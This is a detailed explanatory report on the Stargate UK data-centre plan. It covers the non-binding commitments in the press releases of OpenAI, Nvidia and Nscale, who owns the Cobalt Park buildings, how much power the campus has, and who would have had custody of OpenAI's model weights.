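# Stargate UK: who owns the sites, whether OpenAI became a tenant, and who would hold its model weights

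## The Stargate UK plan and the companies in it

Stargate UK is a plan to run OpenAI's artificial intelligence models on computers in the United Kingdom. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced it on 16 September 2025 with Nvidia, the American chip designer, and Nscale, a young British company that builds and runs data centres for AI. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), OpenAI named one location, Cobalt Park near Newcastle upon Tyne, and said it expected to use others. It intended the plan for customers who care which country their data and computing are in, such as public services, banks and national security bodies. The announcement does not support the common claims that Nscale owns the site and that OpenAI rents it.

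The plan was active for less than seven months. OpenAI and the British government signed a memorandum on AI in July 2025, and the three companies announced Stargate UK that September. OpenAI paused it in April 2026, citing regulation and the cost of energy in a statement (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026). In July 2026 the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before the announcement (summarised in The Next Web, *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project*, 2026). *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Microsoft ended a separate agreement with Nscale at Loughton, in Essex, in October 2026, after grid officials said the site could not have enough power until the 2030s.

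Nscale's Loughton campus is often confused with Stargate UK. In its launch-day release, Nscale (2025) presented Loughton as a project with Microsoft, for 23,040 Nvidia chips, and then introduced Stargate UK with the word "Separately". The Next Web nevertheless treats the two as one project. Its article on Stargate UK focuses on the Loughton site, a scaffolding yard where a Guardian reporter found no building work in March 2026. The yard's condition is evidence about how fast Nscale builds, but not about who owns anything at Cobalt Park, about 250 miles to the north.

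### OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale

OpenAI trains models and sells access to them through ChatGPT subscriptions and an interface that other firms use to build their own products. It opened its first office abroad in London in 2023 and had more than 100 staff in Britain two years later, according to its announcement of the July memorandum (OpenAI, 2025). Civil servants were already using its technology by then, in several tools within Humphrey, the government's AI assistant, and in a chatbot for small businesses. The government could therefore use OpenAI's models without Stargate UK, which would have provided machines in Britain to run them.

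Nvidia designs GPUs, the processors on which most large AI models run, and its part in the plan was to provide access to them. It also owns shares in Nscale, the company that would install the GPUs. Nvidia joined the $1.1 billion funding round that Nscale announced nine days after the Stargate UK launch, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). It invested again when Nscale raised $2 billion in March 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale Raises $2B for AI Infrastructure Expansion With Nvidia, Jane Street Backing* (2026).

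Nscale was to provide the computing capacity itself. It is a new company with an older business behind it. Companies House, the British company register, dates its incorporation to 29 May 2024, as Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained* found. Its chief executive, Josh Payne, had earlier co-founded Arkon Energy, a cryptocurrency-mining business, and Nscale was a spin-off from it. Arkon began in 2021 with a 5-megawatt facility in Brisbane, then bought a data centre in Norway and a large site in Ohio; DCD's *GPU cloud firm Nscale launches offering access to AMD GPUs* gives that history. (DCD is a trade publication on data centres.)

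Arkon mined its own coins and also housed machines for other miners, so Nscale came from a trade that included looking after other people's hardware. That experience is probably more useful for power and cooling than for security, because a bitcoin-mining machine holds nothing nearly as valuable as the contents of a server running a leading AI model.

Nscale has always presented itself as owning the whole chain. In its launch text, which appears in Digitalisation World's *Nscale launches its sustainable high-performance GPU cloud*, Nscale said it owned and operated everything from its modular data centres upwards. That may be one reason people assume it owns Cobalt Park. But the claim describes a business model and is not reliable evidence of who owns a particular building. Even at launch, Nscale offered its service from a data centre in Glomfjord, Norway, that DCD described as Arkon's.

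Ministers called Nscale home-grown, but Computer Weekly pointed out that in the autumn of 2025 four of its seven directors lived in the United States and most of the data centres it had built were in Norway. Payne was then the only director registered as a person with significant control. That may have changed, because Nscale has since taken in a lot of money. Wheatley reports that it filed confidentially for a listing in New York in September 2026.

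How these three companies came to share a project is disputed. 凤凰网's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), a Chinese account of the Guardian's July report, cites anonymous people familiar with the preparations, who told the newspaper that the government hurriedly approached Nscale and OpenAI shortly before President Trump's state visit and asked them to agree on a project at Cobalt Park. Official records that the Guardian obtained under freedom-of-information law fit their account, since they show no meeting between either company and the authorities in North Tyneside, the district that includes Cobalt Park. Nvidia met the regional authority, but only in February 2026. Nscale responded that its chief commercial officer had been to North Tyneside, but did not say whether the officer met any officials there.

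### What "Stargate" and "OpenAI for Countries" mean

The meaning of the name Stargate has changed at least twice. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* introduced it as a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, took financial responsibility and OpenAI took operational responsibility; Oracle and the investor MGX were the other initial shareholders. By May, when OpenAI used the name abroad for a project in Abu Dhabi, its *Introducing Stargate UAE* called Stargate OpenAI's "AI infrastructure platform". In April 2026 OpenAI was calling it an "umbrella for our compute strategy", a phrase published in a Financial Times report and then in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first party Stargate data centers*.

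The Stargate name no longer implies any one legal form, so it isn't enough to establish what arrangement Cobalt Park follows. Tom's Hardware reports that SoftBank agreed to own and develop a data centre in Texas, while OpenAI would design it and operate it on a long lease. OpenAI would be a tenant there in the full sense, and would also run the machines. In Norway, the industrial group Aker contributed $285 million of cash and land for a 9.3% stake, and OpenAI was to be what Bloomberg called an "anchor customer", which might hold no lease at all.

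OpenAI for Countries is the programme through which OpenAI offers such projects to governments. OpenAI launched it on 7 May 2025 as an initiative within Stargate, with a first target of ten projects (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI offered to help build data centres inside partner countries, in coordination with the US government, and to supply a version of ChatGPT adapted to each country. Partner countries would in turn invest in the wider Stargate project. OpenAI also promised to keep investing in the security of its models, including the physical security of the data centres that run them. The promise was general and did not specify how OpenAI would divide the work with a local operator. OpenAI described Stargate UK as the latest rollout of this programme.

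### The memorandum of July 2025

On 21 July 2025, two months before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and Kyle's ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is short and ends with a line making it "voluntary, not legally binding". It also leaves the government's later purchasing decisions open. OpenAI used similar language that day, listing "non-binding commitments to explore" various subjects.

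On infrastructure, OpenAI agreed to work with the department to identify possible ways to meet the goals of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's AI strategy of January 2025. This might include exploring a role for OpenAI in AI Growth Zones, areas that the government designates for faster planning and power connections. The two sides might also look into building research facilities. The text does not specify a site, a sum of money or a quantity of chips, and neither Nscale nor Nvidia is a party to it.

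OpenAI later presented Stargate UK as following from this memorandum, which is chronologically accurate. But the memorandum creates almost no rights. Nobody could rely on it to claim space in a building, and the government could not use it to make OpenAI build anything.

Little seems to have happened under the memorandum's other headings either. The department said in answer to a later freedom-of-information request that it had run no trials under the memorandum. Trials would belong to the part on using AI in government and business, so the answer is weak evidence about data centres, but it suggests the memorandum was far from a working programme.

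### Weights, sites and tenants

The rest of the subject depends on a few terms that press coverage tends to blur.

A model like the ones behind ChatGPT consists largely of its weights, an enormous set of numbers that the developer produces through training. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model, with or without the developer's consent, and they are among OpenAI's most valuable assets. When someone in Leeds uses ordinary ChatGPT, their text goes to a data centre that may be in another country, and only the reply comes back. Local serving means answering users' requests on computers inside the country, which requires a copy of the weights there, so Stargate UK would have brought a copy to England.

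In September 2025, OpenAI said only that it would explore offtake, an energy-industry term for a customer buying or renting capacity that another company builds. The Guardian took this to mean that OpenAI would consider buying or renting 8,000 GPUs. OpenAI would own the machines, which would be in another company's building, only if it bought them. It wouldn't need a right in the land in either case.

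The site owner holds either the freehold of the land and building (ownership without a time limit) or a long lease on them. The operator is the company that runs the servers and the network. One company can be both, but operators commonly rent space in a building owned by a property investor.

Tenancy is the most ambiguous of these words. In English law a tenant has exclusive possession of premises for a term, so the tenant can keep out everyone else, including the landlord, except where the lease reserves rights of entry. In the data centre industry "tenant" can mean any large customer. Microsoft's abandoned deal at Loughton shows the difference. DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex* says Microsoft would have been the "anchor tenant". The news agency AFP, in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026),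 wrote that Microsoft had agreed to lease computing capacity. Wheatley describes Microsoft as renting AI infrastructure. All three describe the same agreement, but under the second and third descriptions Microsoft might never have had exclusive possession of any part of the site.

Operator access means any way the operator and its staff can get at a customer's servers, whether in person, by logging in as an administrator, or over the network. Custody is practical control over the machines and keys that a copy of the weights depends on. It is separate from legal rights in the weights. A parking attendant who holds a car's keys has custody of the car and could drive it away, even though the driver still owns it. Encryption and other safeguards can limit what an operator can do, so custody may be divided between the operator and OpenAI.

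### Three questions, and whose law answers them

Anyone judging an arrangement like this one has to ask who owns the site, what rights OpenAI has there, and who could access the model weights. Most descriptions of Stargate UK start with ownership, but knowing who owns a site does little to establish who could access the weights. A pension fund might own the building and have no way to enter the server hall. OpenAI might have the use of thousands of GPUs for years under a service contract without holding any interest in the property. An operator with administrator access might be able to copy a model regardless of the length of its own lease.

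The sites that the pause affected are in north Tyneside and around Blyth in Northumberland, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. Both places are in England, so the law of England and Wales governs who holds the freehold at Cobalt Park and whether a given agreement amounts to a lease. Scotland and Northern Ireland each have their own land law. The parties to a contract for computing services can choose a foreign law to govern it, and an American customer might well want to. That choice would not displace English rules on title to the land or put the machines beyond the reach of the British state. The state's main powers over companies and infrastructure of this kind come from Acts of Parliament that apply across the United Kingdom.

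## What the published terms commit each party to

No contract for Stargate UK is public. The best evidence of what the companies had agreed is the wording of a handful of press releases, most from the evening of 16 September 2025. In those releases, OpenAI committed to "explore" taking computing capacity from Nscale. Nobody has published a firmer promise from OpenAI, although the government and the press soon described one.

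### From "explore" to "take"

For the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "will explore offtake" of "up to 8,000" GPUs, a number that it said could later grow to 31,000. Nscale used nearly the same wording, which suggests that the two companies had agreed on it.

This sentence commits OpenAI to very little. OpenAI would only explore a purchase, and "up to 8,000" sets a maximum but no minimum, so an order for 500 GPUs would fit the wording, as would no order at all. The first quarter of 2026 could be when OpenAI would get the GPUs or only when it would explore buying them. The larger figure of 31,000 has no date.

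Officials described this as a purchase the same evening. The UK government's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs* said the first phase would "see OpenAI take up to 8,000 GPUs" early the next year. Further down, the wording is tentative again, with Nscale's chips "expected" at Cobalt Park and OpenAI "poised" to be their first user. The government's other release that evening, *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*, included a "major deal struck" between Nscale, Nvidia and OpenAI.

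Eight days later, the UK government published *North East AI Growth Zone taskforce launched*, about a group of local businesses and universities that would help get the sites running. It stated that phase one "will see up to 8,000 NVIDIA GPUs deployed" early in 2026. This wording no longer mentions OpenAI's decision on whether to buy, or who would deploy the GPUs.

Press reports made the commitments sound firmer than the published terms did. MLex's *OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale to launch AI compute project Stargate UK* (2025), a regulatory news summary with the same timestamp as Nscale's own release (10:30 p.m. in London), reported that "an initial 8,000" GPUs were on their way. It omitted the "up to" and cited the technology ministry. Converge Digest's *Nscale confirms UK expansion with Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI*, a trade report, said Stargate UK "will begin operations in early 2026". By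 the time of the pause, The Independent's *OpenAI says energy costs and regulation hold back major UK investment* (2026) said OpenAI "had agreed to deploy" the project in the north-east. In July, The Next Web wrote that the project had "promised" the GPUs.

Reporters have good reason to trust a government press release, so these writers were not necessarily careless. But their accounts make it seem that OpenAI broke an agreement in April 2026, when no published text shows that it made one. OpenAI's own wording hardly changed. It used the verb "explore" in September, and the pause statement that Bloomberg quoted said "we continue to explore Stargate UK".

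### What each party undertook

In its announcement, OpenAI said it was "committed" to helping Britain prepare its workforce. It said it would bring OpenAI Academy, its programme of AI courses, to the country to support a government aim to train 7.5 million workers by 2030. Its only promise about the GPUs was to explore the possibility.

Nscale came closer to making a commitment. It wrote that it "will deploy" up to 58,640 Nvidia GPUs across the United Kingdom, and OpenAI wrote that Nscale was "set to significantly expand" its planned British capacity for the project. But Nscale did not say who it was obligated to or what would happen if it fell short, and more than half of the GPUs depended on OpenAI's decision.

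OpenAI's phrase for Nvidia's part, "provide access", could mean selling GPUs, renting them out or giving Nscale priority in supply. NVIDIA (2025) was much more definite about the outcome in its own release, writing that Stargate UK would have GPUs of Nvidia's newest type, Blackwell Ultra, "operating in Nscale's U.K. data centers by 2026". This is the most confident description of Stargate UK by any of the three companies, and the only one with an explicit disclaimer. Under the legal notice at the end of the release, Nvidia's expectations about arrangements with other companies are forward-looking statements that may prove materially wrong and that it has no duty to update. Companies with shares listed in the United States routinely attach such notices.

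The government did not promise to buy anything. It designated the growth zone and gave its taskforce the job of clearing planning problems, finding more investment and securing energy. It also named OpenAI among the American companies that were committing a combined £31 billion to Britain. This is a different figure from the £30 billion it attached to the growth zone, and the UK government itemised most of it:

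- Microsoft: £22 billion
- Google: £5 billion
- CoreWeave, an AI cloud company: £1.5 billion
- Salesforce: £1.4 billion
- AI Pathfinder: just over £1 billion
- BlackRock: £500 million
- Scale AI: £39 million

These add up to about £31.4 billion, which accounts for the whole total without any money from OpenAI or Nscale. Stargate UK seems to have added a well-known name to the package but no money.

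### How Nscale reached 58,640

Nscale's headline number is the sum of three projects, and it described each of them with a different degree of firmness.

| Project | GPUs | Share of total | Nscale's wording in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loughton, for Microsoft | 23,040 | 39% | the companies "have entered a commitment" |
| DGX Cloud, Nvidia's service for renting out computing power | 4,600 | 8% | Nscale "will also deploy" them |
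| Stargate UK | 31,000 | 53% | OpenAI "will explore offtake" |
| Total | 58,640 | 100% | "overall commitment of up to 58,640" |

The figures add up to the announced total only if the 31,000 includes the first 8,000. Nscale took the highest number that OpenAI might one day want and added it in full to the other two. With only the first phase of Stargate UK, the total would have been 35,640. Without Stargate UK, it would have been 27,640, less than half of what Nscale announced. The words "up to" make the figure technically defensible, but calling it an "overall commitment" is harder to defend because about 53% of it was capacity that OpenAI had said it might explore.

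The government and NVIDIA then rounded the number up, writing of up to 60,000 GPUs from Nscale. NVIDIA used "up to" in its summary but dropped it further down, where it wrote in the present tense of "60,000 NVIDIA GPUs now being established in the U.K." Those 60,000 made up half of the 120,000 GPUs that NVIDIA and the government announced for the whole country, so roughly a quarter of the national figure depended on the same tentative sentence about OpenAI.

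Microsoft left Loughton in October 2026. It had been the site's only publicly announced customer, according to *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (Collins, 2026). *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (Radar Digital, 2026) links the departure to all 23,040 GPUs and adds that Nscale was looking for alternatives to keep the site going. Together with OpenAI's pause, this leaves 54,040 of the 58,640 GPUs, about 92%, without a publicly named active customer. The exception is the 4,600 GPUs for DGX Cloud.

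### Cobalt Park, and what the texts leave out

The launch texts named only one site, Cobalt Park, and gave no number of GPUs for it. OpenAI and Nscale wrote that they expected to base the project across a number of sites, "including" Cobalt Park. The government expected the park to host "some of the initial deployment". Guy Marsden, the park's director, said in the taskforce release that the park was proud to "host part of" Stargate UK. The Independent later listed Blyth as a site too, but at the launch the UK government had described Stargate UK as separate from the investment company Blackstone's project there.

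At Loughton, Nscale planned 50 megawatts for 23,040 GPUs, or a little over 2 kilowatts each. At that rate, the first 8,000 GPUs would need roughly 17 megawatts and the full 31,000 roughly 67. In April 2026, Computer Weekly put the existing data centre capacity at Cobalt Park at about 35 megawatts and found no planning applications or construction for more. The first phase might therefore have fitted into existing buildings, if enough of their capacity was free. Marsden was advertising "ready-to-use data centres". The lack of a planning application is thus fairly weak evidence that nothing was happening with the first 8,000 GPUs, though several reports treated it as a sign of inactivity. It is much better evidence about the full 31,000, which would have needed new capacity there or elsewhere.

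Anyone assessing the arrangement would want to know several other things, and the launch texts answer few of them.

| Matter | Nearest thing to an answer in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Who owns the site | None. Nvidia mentioned "Nscale's U.K. data centers" without naming a building |
| Any lease, price or length of term | None |
| Who would own the GPUs | None. The government expected Nscale to roll them out, and "offtake" covers both buying and renting |
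| Who would run the servers | Nvidia wrote that its partners, Nscale among them, would "build and operate" the new AI data centres |
| Which models would run there | Nvidia expected OpenAI to serve its models, including GPT-5 |
| Who would hold the encryption keys | None |
| What would happen to the equipment and the weights if OpenAI left | None |

Nvidia's phrase "Nscale's U.K. data centers" comes closest of any of the texts to supporting the common belief that Nscale owns the site. It is weak evidence, because a company that runs servers in a rented hall might also call the place its data centre. The phrase is better evidence that Nscale would be the operator, which fits the government's expectation that Nscale would install the chips. How Nscale and OpenAI would have divided the work of running them is still unknown.

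The mention of GPT-5 matters more than it may seem. Nvidia called it OpenAI's "latest and most advanced reasoning model". If that expectation was right, the plan was to put a copy of OpenAI's best weights on the British machines, and not some smaller model that it could better afford to lose. That makes the missing answer about encryption keys more serious. (Nvidia was describing a customer's plans, though, and OpenAI named no model in its own announcement.)

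Little can be inferred from these gaps. Press releases rarely mention keys or exit terms, which belong in a full contract, and the companies may have discussed all of this privately. But the announcements don't prove that there is a lease, or that control over the weights is divided in any particular way.

### "Joint venture" and "sovereign"

Three companies said they were establishing Stargate UK together, but neither they nor the government called it a joint venture at the launch. OpenAI called it a "partnership" and Nscale an "overarching infrastructure platform". A joint venture normally has a jointly owned company, or at least an agreement on how the partners share costs, control and profits.

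Nscale did form a joint venture in Norway. *Nscale Forms $1 Billion AI Data Center Joint Venture with Aker* (2025), by Winston & Strawn, the law firm that acted for Nscale, describes a company split 50/50 between Nscale and Aker to develop Stargate Norway. OpenAI was not an owner, but the law firm described the project as "in partnership with OpenAI", much the same language as in Britain two months later. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had only been in talks about capacity at the site and never concluded an agreement with Nscale. Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more chips there instead. The Norwegian project is probably the best guide to what "partnership" meant in Britain, because two of the same companies were using the same brand in the same year. If anything, it was further along than the British one, since it had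 an owner with money and a definite site.

A search for a British equivalent turns up no company called Stargate UK among the Companies House pages that search engines index, only unrelated businesses with similar names. One of them, in Companies House's *Company Overview for STARGATE GROUP LTD*, is a Wembley firm from 2023 registered for retail and passenger transport. The filing history in Companies House's *NSCALE GLOBAL HOLDINGS LIMITED* shows new directors joining the board in early 2026, including Nick Clegg and Sheryl Sandberg, but it could not settle the matter because companies don't have to file their customer contracts there. There is no evidence of a joint venture in these records, but they don't rule one out, because the partners could have used another name, registered a company abroad or relied on a contract alone.

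Nearly everyone involved used the word "sovereign", which the government had already defined. Matt Clifford, the entrepreneur who wrote the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* for ministers, divided computing power into three kinds. Sovereign compute, in the law firm Wiggin's summary, is "owned and/or allocated by the public sector". Newstex's *UK government betting big on AI* describes the other two as domestic compute, which private companies own and operate, and international compute, which is overseas and available to Britain through agreements with partners. In their response to the plan, ministers accepted a recommendation to expand sovereign compute at least twentyfold by 2030.

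By that definition Stargate UK was domestic compute. Private companies would have owned and run it, and the launch texts don't give any public body a share in the machines or the right to decide who uses them. Government departments might have become customers, but that wouldn't have let them allocate the rest of the capacity. OpenAI used "sovereign capacity" in another sense, to mean computers in Britain for work "where jurisdiction matters".

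Both meanings are reasonable, but officials switched from one to the other without saying so. In January 2025 "sovereign" referred to public ownership or allocation; by September the UK government was calling a private project "a sovereign AI infrastructure platform". The announcements support only the claim that the machines would be in the country. They don't establish that the state could direct the machines in an emergency or that no foreign company controlled them, though a hospital or ministry that relied on the label might have assumed either.

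### Telling a commitment from an intention

The Stargate UK press release didn't commit OpenAI to anything of substance. OpenAI could have kept its word by holding a few meetings. Even a signed promise to explore would probably have given Nscale little to enforce, because English courts generally won't enforce a bare agreement to negotiate.

A published statement can commit a company only if the company made it about itself. When the government wrote that OpenAI would "take" GPUs, it was predicting another party's conduct, which placed no obligation on OpenAI. The same is true of Nvidia's sentence about GPT-5.

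Nscale also described Loughton in more detail than Stargate UK. For Loughton, it gave the chip model (the GB300), the exact number of chips, a power figure and a delivery quarter. For Stargate UK, it gave round numbers, unspecified "NVIDIA GPUs" and no power figure. This suggests that engineers had worked on the Loughton project but not on Stargate UK. Detail is a limited clue, though, because Microsoft had "entered a commitment" at Loughton and still left. A commitment can depend on conditions that the parties leave out of the press release, such as a power connection by a certain date.

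Even an announced contract may not have been signed. The Guardian found in March 2026, as The Next Web recounts, that the government had announced a £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale that nobody had signed. The technology department admitted that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". Evidence of a commitment would be a document or an act that binds a party or costs it money, such as a signed agreement, an order for chips or a deposit on a power connection. No such evidence has come to light for OpenAI's part in Stargate UK.

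There are also some signs that no final agreement existed. One of the Guardian's anonymous sources called the project a government publicity exercise that never had a chance of being built, according to an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, carried by 凤凰网. That source may have had reasons to blame the government. Briefly's news digest *OpenAI's flagship UK data centre hits the buffers* preserves a report from after the first quarter of 2026, which is stronger evidence if accurate. It said that work at Cobalt Park had not begun and that OpenAI and Nscale were understood to be still negotiating commercial terms. Both companies declined to comment. By that account, the negotiations were continuing about six months after the government had announced a "major deal struck".

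## Who owns Cobalt Park and the other sites

No published record found so far shows that Nscale or OpenAI holds a freehold, a lease or an option at Cobalt Park. The one working data centre on the campus belongs, in a loose sense, to the local operator Stellium Datacenters. Two partnerships of private investors held the two empty buildings beside it in 2019. These findings come from court judgments, a stock exchange notice and the companies' own statements. Copies of the title registers, which anyone can buy, would be better evidence.

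### How to find out who owns an English data centre

HM Land Registry keeps the official register of land in England and Wales and sells copies of its entries for a few pounds each. Every registered freehold has its own title, and so does every lease granted for more than seven years, because the holder has to register it. One building can therefore have three or four titles, each in a different company's name. According to the standard wording on the registry's copies, the proprietorship register "identifies the owner", and the charges register contains mortgages and other matters that affect the land.

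A company may have only an option, which is a right to buy or lease the land later. It can protect the option by having a notice put on the owner's title. It does not have to do this, but without a notice, someone who bought the land could usually ignore the option.

Leases of seven years or less can stay off the register, and a contract for computing services would never be on it. The register can also be months out of date. HM Land Registry's *Summary of freehold*, the page its online search produces, warns that the service can't tell users whether an application is pending. In January, Hormozi (2025) asked on the registry's help forum why land his firm had bought "a while ago" was still listed under the previous company, and a member of staff replied that the application had been in the queue since September. So a name on the register is strong evidence of ownership, but a missing name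 is only moderate evidence against it.

The register of charges at Companies House, which records the security that companies give their lenders, lists four charges against Nscale Global Holdings. The company has cleared three of them, and the fourth, from June 2025, is in favour of Macquarie Bank. This is evidence that Nscale borrowed against some of its assets, but the lender's name doesn't show whether they included land. The parent company's list also might not show a site that Nscale bought for cash or through a subsidiary.

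A planning applicant doesn't have to own the land, so the ownership certificate in the application is often more useful than the applicant's name for working out who does. In the certificate, the applicant states either that it is the sole owner or that it has notified the other owners. "Owner" here includes anyone whose lease has at least seven years left.

A data centre site is worth much less without a grid connection, though having one doesn't establish who holds title to the site. In *Unlocking value in UK data centre M&A transactions*, the law firm BCLP advises buyers to check a site's connection agreement for the maximum power it can draw and for the cost and timing of any upgrade. These agreements are normally private, so outsiders depend on figures that owners and brokers choose to publish.

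### The three buildings at Cobalt Park

The campus occupies part of a former semiconductor plant. Siemens ran the plant and sold it to Atmel, an American chipmaker, which still owned the site in 2006, according to the summary of the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Cobalt Data Centre 2 LLP and another)* (2024). The site was in an enterprise zone, where investors in new buildings could claim generous tax relief, but the zone was about to expire. Atmel set up a developer and a contractor and had them sign a building contract just before the deadline, hoping to preserve the relief. It later sold both companies to Highbridge, the property group that developed Cobalt Park. The two companies built three data centres (DC1, DC2 and DC3) under the much-amended contract.

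Highbridge started DC1 in 2009 without a customer. It offered the halls "on a leasehold basis", according to Europe Real Estate's *Planning consent secured for Cobalt Park Data Centre Campus (UK)*, so its business was letting data centres to other companies. Its spokesman at the time, Guy Marsden, was advertising "ready-to-use data centres" as the park's director in September 2025. If he was still speaking for Highbridge, that offer came from the landlord's side, not Nscale.

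**DC1.** In December 2021 Digital 9 Infrastructure, an investment trust listed in London, bought an interest in DC1 for £15 million. Stellium was already running the building under a 25-year lease, according to Digitalisation World's *Digital 9 Infrastructure makes £15 million acquisition*. When the trust sold the interest in June 2025, its formal notice to the stock exchange, *Completed sale of SeaEdge UK1 and full repayment of RCF* (2025), described it as "a sub-lease" of one data centre and its landing station for undersea cables. Colo-X, a data centre broker, describes the 2021 purchase as the freehold of the whole campus. That is almost certainly wrong, since it contradicts the notice, and a listed company has much more to lose from an error there than a broker has from one on its website.

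The interest in DC1 is a sub-lease, which is a lease granted by a tenant, so there should be a head tenant above it and a freeholder above that. Neither has been identified.

In 2025 Stellium bought the company that was its landlord at DC1 for £10.7 million. BDO, the accountancy firm that advised on the deal, wrote that this company "owns" DC1. Stellium Datacenters (2025) said that September that Stellium "owns and operates" one of the country's largest data centres of its type. People in the property business often use "owns" for a long lease that they can sell. Stellium has a strong position in the building, but the terms of the leases above it could still limit what it may alter or whom it may let in.

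The best evidence on DC2 and DC3, the two empty buildings, is a tax judgment, the Upper Tribunal's *[2019] UKUT 0342 (TCC)* (2019). In April 2011 two investor partnerships, Cobalt Data Centre 2 LLP and Cobalt Data Centre 3 LLP, bought interests in the planned buildings from Highbridge's developer company. They paid about £154 million and £110 million, although the building contracts were worth about £55 million and £42 million. They also owed ground rent, which suggests that they held long leases under someone else's freehold. The contractor finished both buildings to "shell and core", meaning the structure and basic services without the equipment a customer would need. No tenant had taken either building by 2019.

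| Building | Completed | Technical floor space | Holder, on the latest evidence | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC1 | 2011 | 4,264 m² | Stellium, by a sub-lease it acquired in June 2025 | Operating |
| DC2 | January 2013 | 3,360 m² | Cobalt Data Centre 2 LLP, as of 2019 | Shell |
| DC3 | December 2012 | 2,400 m² | Cobalt Data Centre 3 LLP, as of 2019 | Shell |

Baxtel's *Stellium*, a page in a data centre directory, lists all three buildings under Stellium's name. It adds that Highbridge completed DC2 and DC3, markets them for lease and has not fitted them out. These details don't establish that either company owned the shells. According to the tribunal, Highbridge's developer company had agreed to look for tenants on the partnerships' behalf, and the partnerships kept the final decision on any lease.

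Under the partnership agreements that the Upper Tribunal described, selling the whole interest in a shell needed the consent of every member, and City AM's *Supreme Court* puts the membership at about 400 people. After the first seven years, a long lease needed approval from only about 75% of those voting. If those rules still applied in 2025, a company in a hurry would have had a much better chance of leasing a shell than of buying it.

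The partnerships may have sold the buildings since 2019 without it becoming widely known. The rules were meant to protect the investors' tax relief, which the Supreme Court denied them in November 2024. The developer had also agreed to cover the partnerships' costs for up to 15 years while the buildings stood empty. If that period began with the purchase, it ended in April 2026, and the partnerships would have wanted a tenant or a buyer before then. Anyone checking the site should therefore order the current titles for DC2 and DC3 first.

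### Looking for Nscale at Cobalt Park

In January 2025 North Tyneside Council published a notice of planning application 24/01678/FULM. The council's *Hall 1 Data Centre 1 9 Cobalt Park Way* (2025) describes a plan to remove DC1's existing cooling plant and diesel generators and install 15 modular units, each containing a plant room with generators and chillers stacked above. The work would substantially renew the building's power and cooling. It could suit AI servers, which run hot, so the application might seem like preparation for Stargate UK.

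The notice gives the applicant only as "C/O Agent", apparently because someone put part of an address where the name should be. The applicant was most likely Stellium, which was running the building. The application form and its ownership certificate should show who applied. The timing makes a link with OpenAI less likely, because the notice came out eight months before the Stargate UK launch and six months before the memorandum with the government. The notice is also consistent with Computer Weekly's later finding of no applications for more data centre capacity, since this application was for new plant at an existing building.

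Stellium issued a statement two days after the launch welcoming the AI Growth Zone. Its chief executive, Noel Meaney, said he was delighted to "help support world leading AI tech companies", but didn't name Nscale or OpenAI. Stellium would probably have wanted to advertise a deal with either of them, though confidentiality terms could have prevented it. Stellium also offers "powered-shell data centres", so Nscale could have approached it as well as Highbridge for space.

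Nscale would not have needed to own anything at Cobalt Park, because it could have taken an ordinary lease, as it already does elsewhere. It is using a leased facility at Barstow in Texas, where it plans to install 104,000 GPUs for Microsoft, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*. The lack of any visible lease or option at Cobalt Park does not rule one out. A short lease need not be registered, a longer one might be awaiting registration, and the two companies were reportedly still negotiating their own terms in the spring of 2026.

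### Whether the campus had enough power

At Loughton's planned rate of 2.17 kilowatts (kW) per GPU, Stargate UK would have needed about 17 megawatts (MW) for its first 8,000 GPUs and 67 MW for all 31,000. That rate includes each GPU's share of the power for other equipment, such as processors, networking and probably cooling. For an earlier version of the Loughton plan, Capacity Media's *Nscale to invest £2bn in UK data centres for AI computing expansion* reported up to 45,000 chips of the previous generation on a site that could grow from 50 to 90 MW. If the 45,000 chips needed the full 90 MW, each would have used 2 kW, close to the later figure.

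Published figures for Cobalt Park vary with what the source is counting. The table converts them into GPUs at the Loughton rate.

| What is counted | Power | GPUs it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| DC1, four halls at 2 MW each (Colo-X) | 8 MW | about 3,700 |
| DC1's capacity at the 2021 sale (Digitalisation World) | 10.6 MW | about 4,900 |
| DC1 with every hall raised to 4 MW, the most Colo-X suggests | 16 MW | about 7,400 |
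| All three buildings at 8 MW each (Colo-X) | 24 MW | about 11,100 |
| The campus grid connection (Digitalisation World) | up to 80 MW | about 36,900 |
| The connection with its possible expansion (Colo-X) | 120 MW | about 55,300 |

DC1 as equipped could not have run the first 8,000 GPUs, even if Stellium had moved every other customer out. Computer Weekly's figure of about 35 MW for the park and the 32 MW in Colo-X's headline probably include space that nobody has fitted out, so neither shows that the park was ready for the first phase. To reach 8,000 GPUs, someone would have had to upgrade DC1 heavily, fit out at least one of the shells or bring in new buildings. The tribunal says £36 million was set aside in 2011 to fit out a shell, apparently DC2, for ordinary servers.

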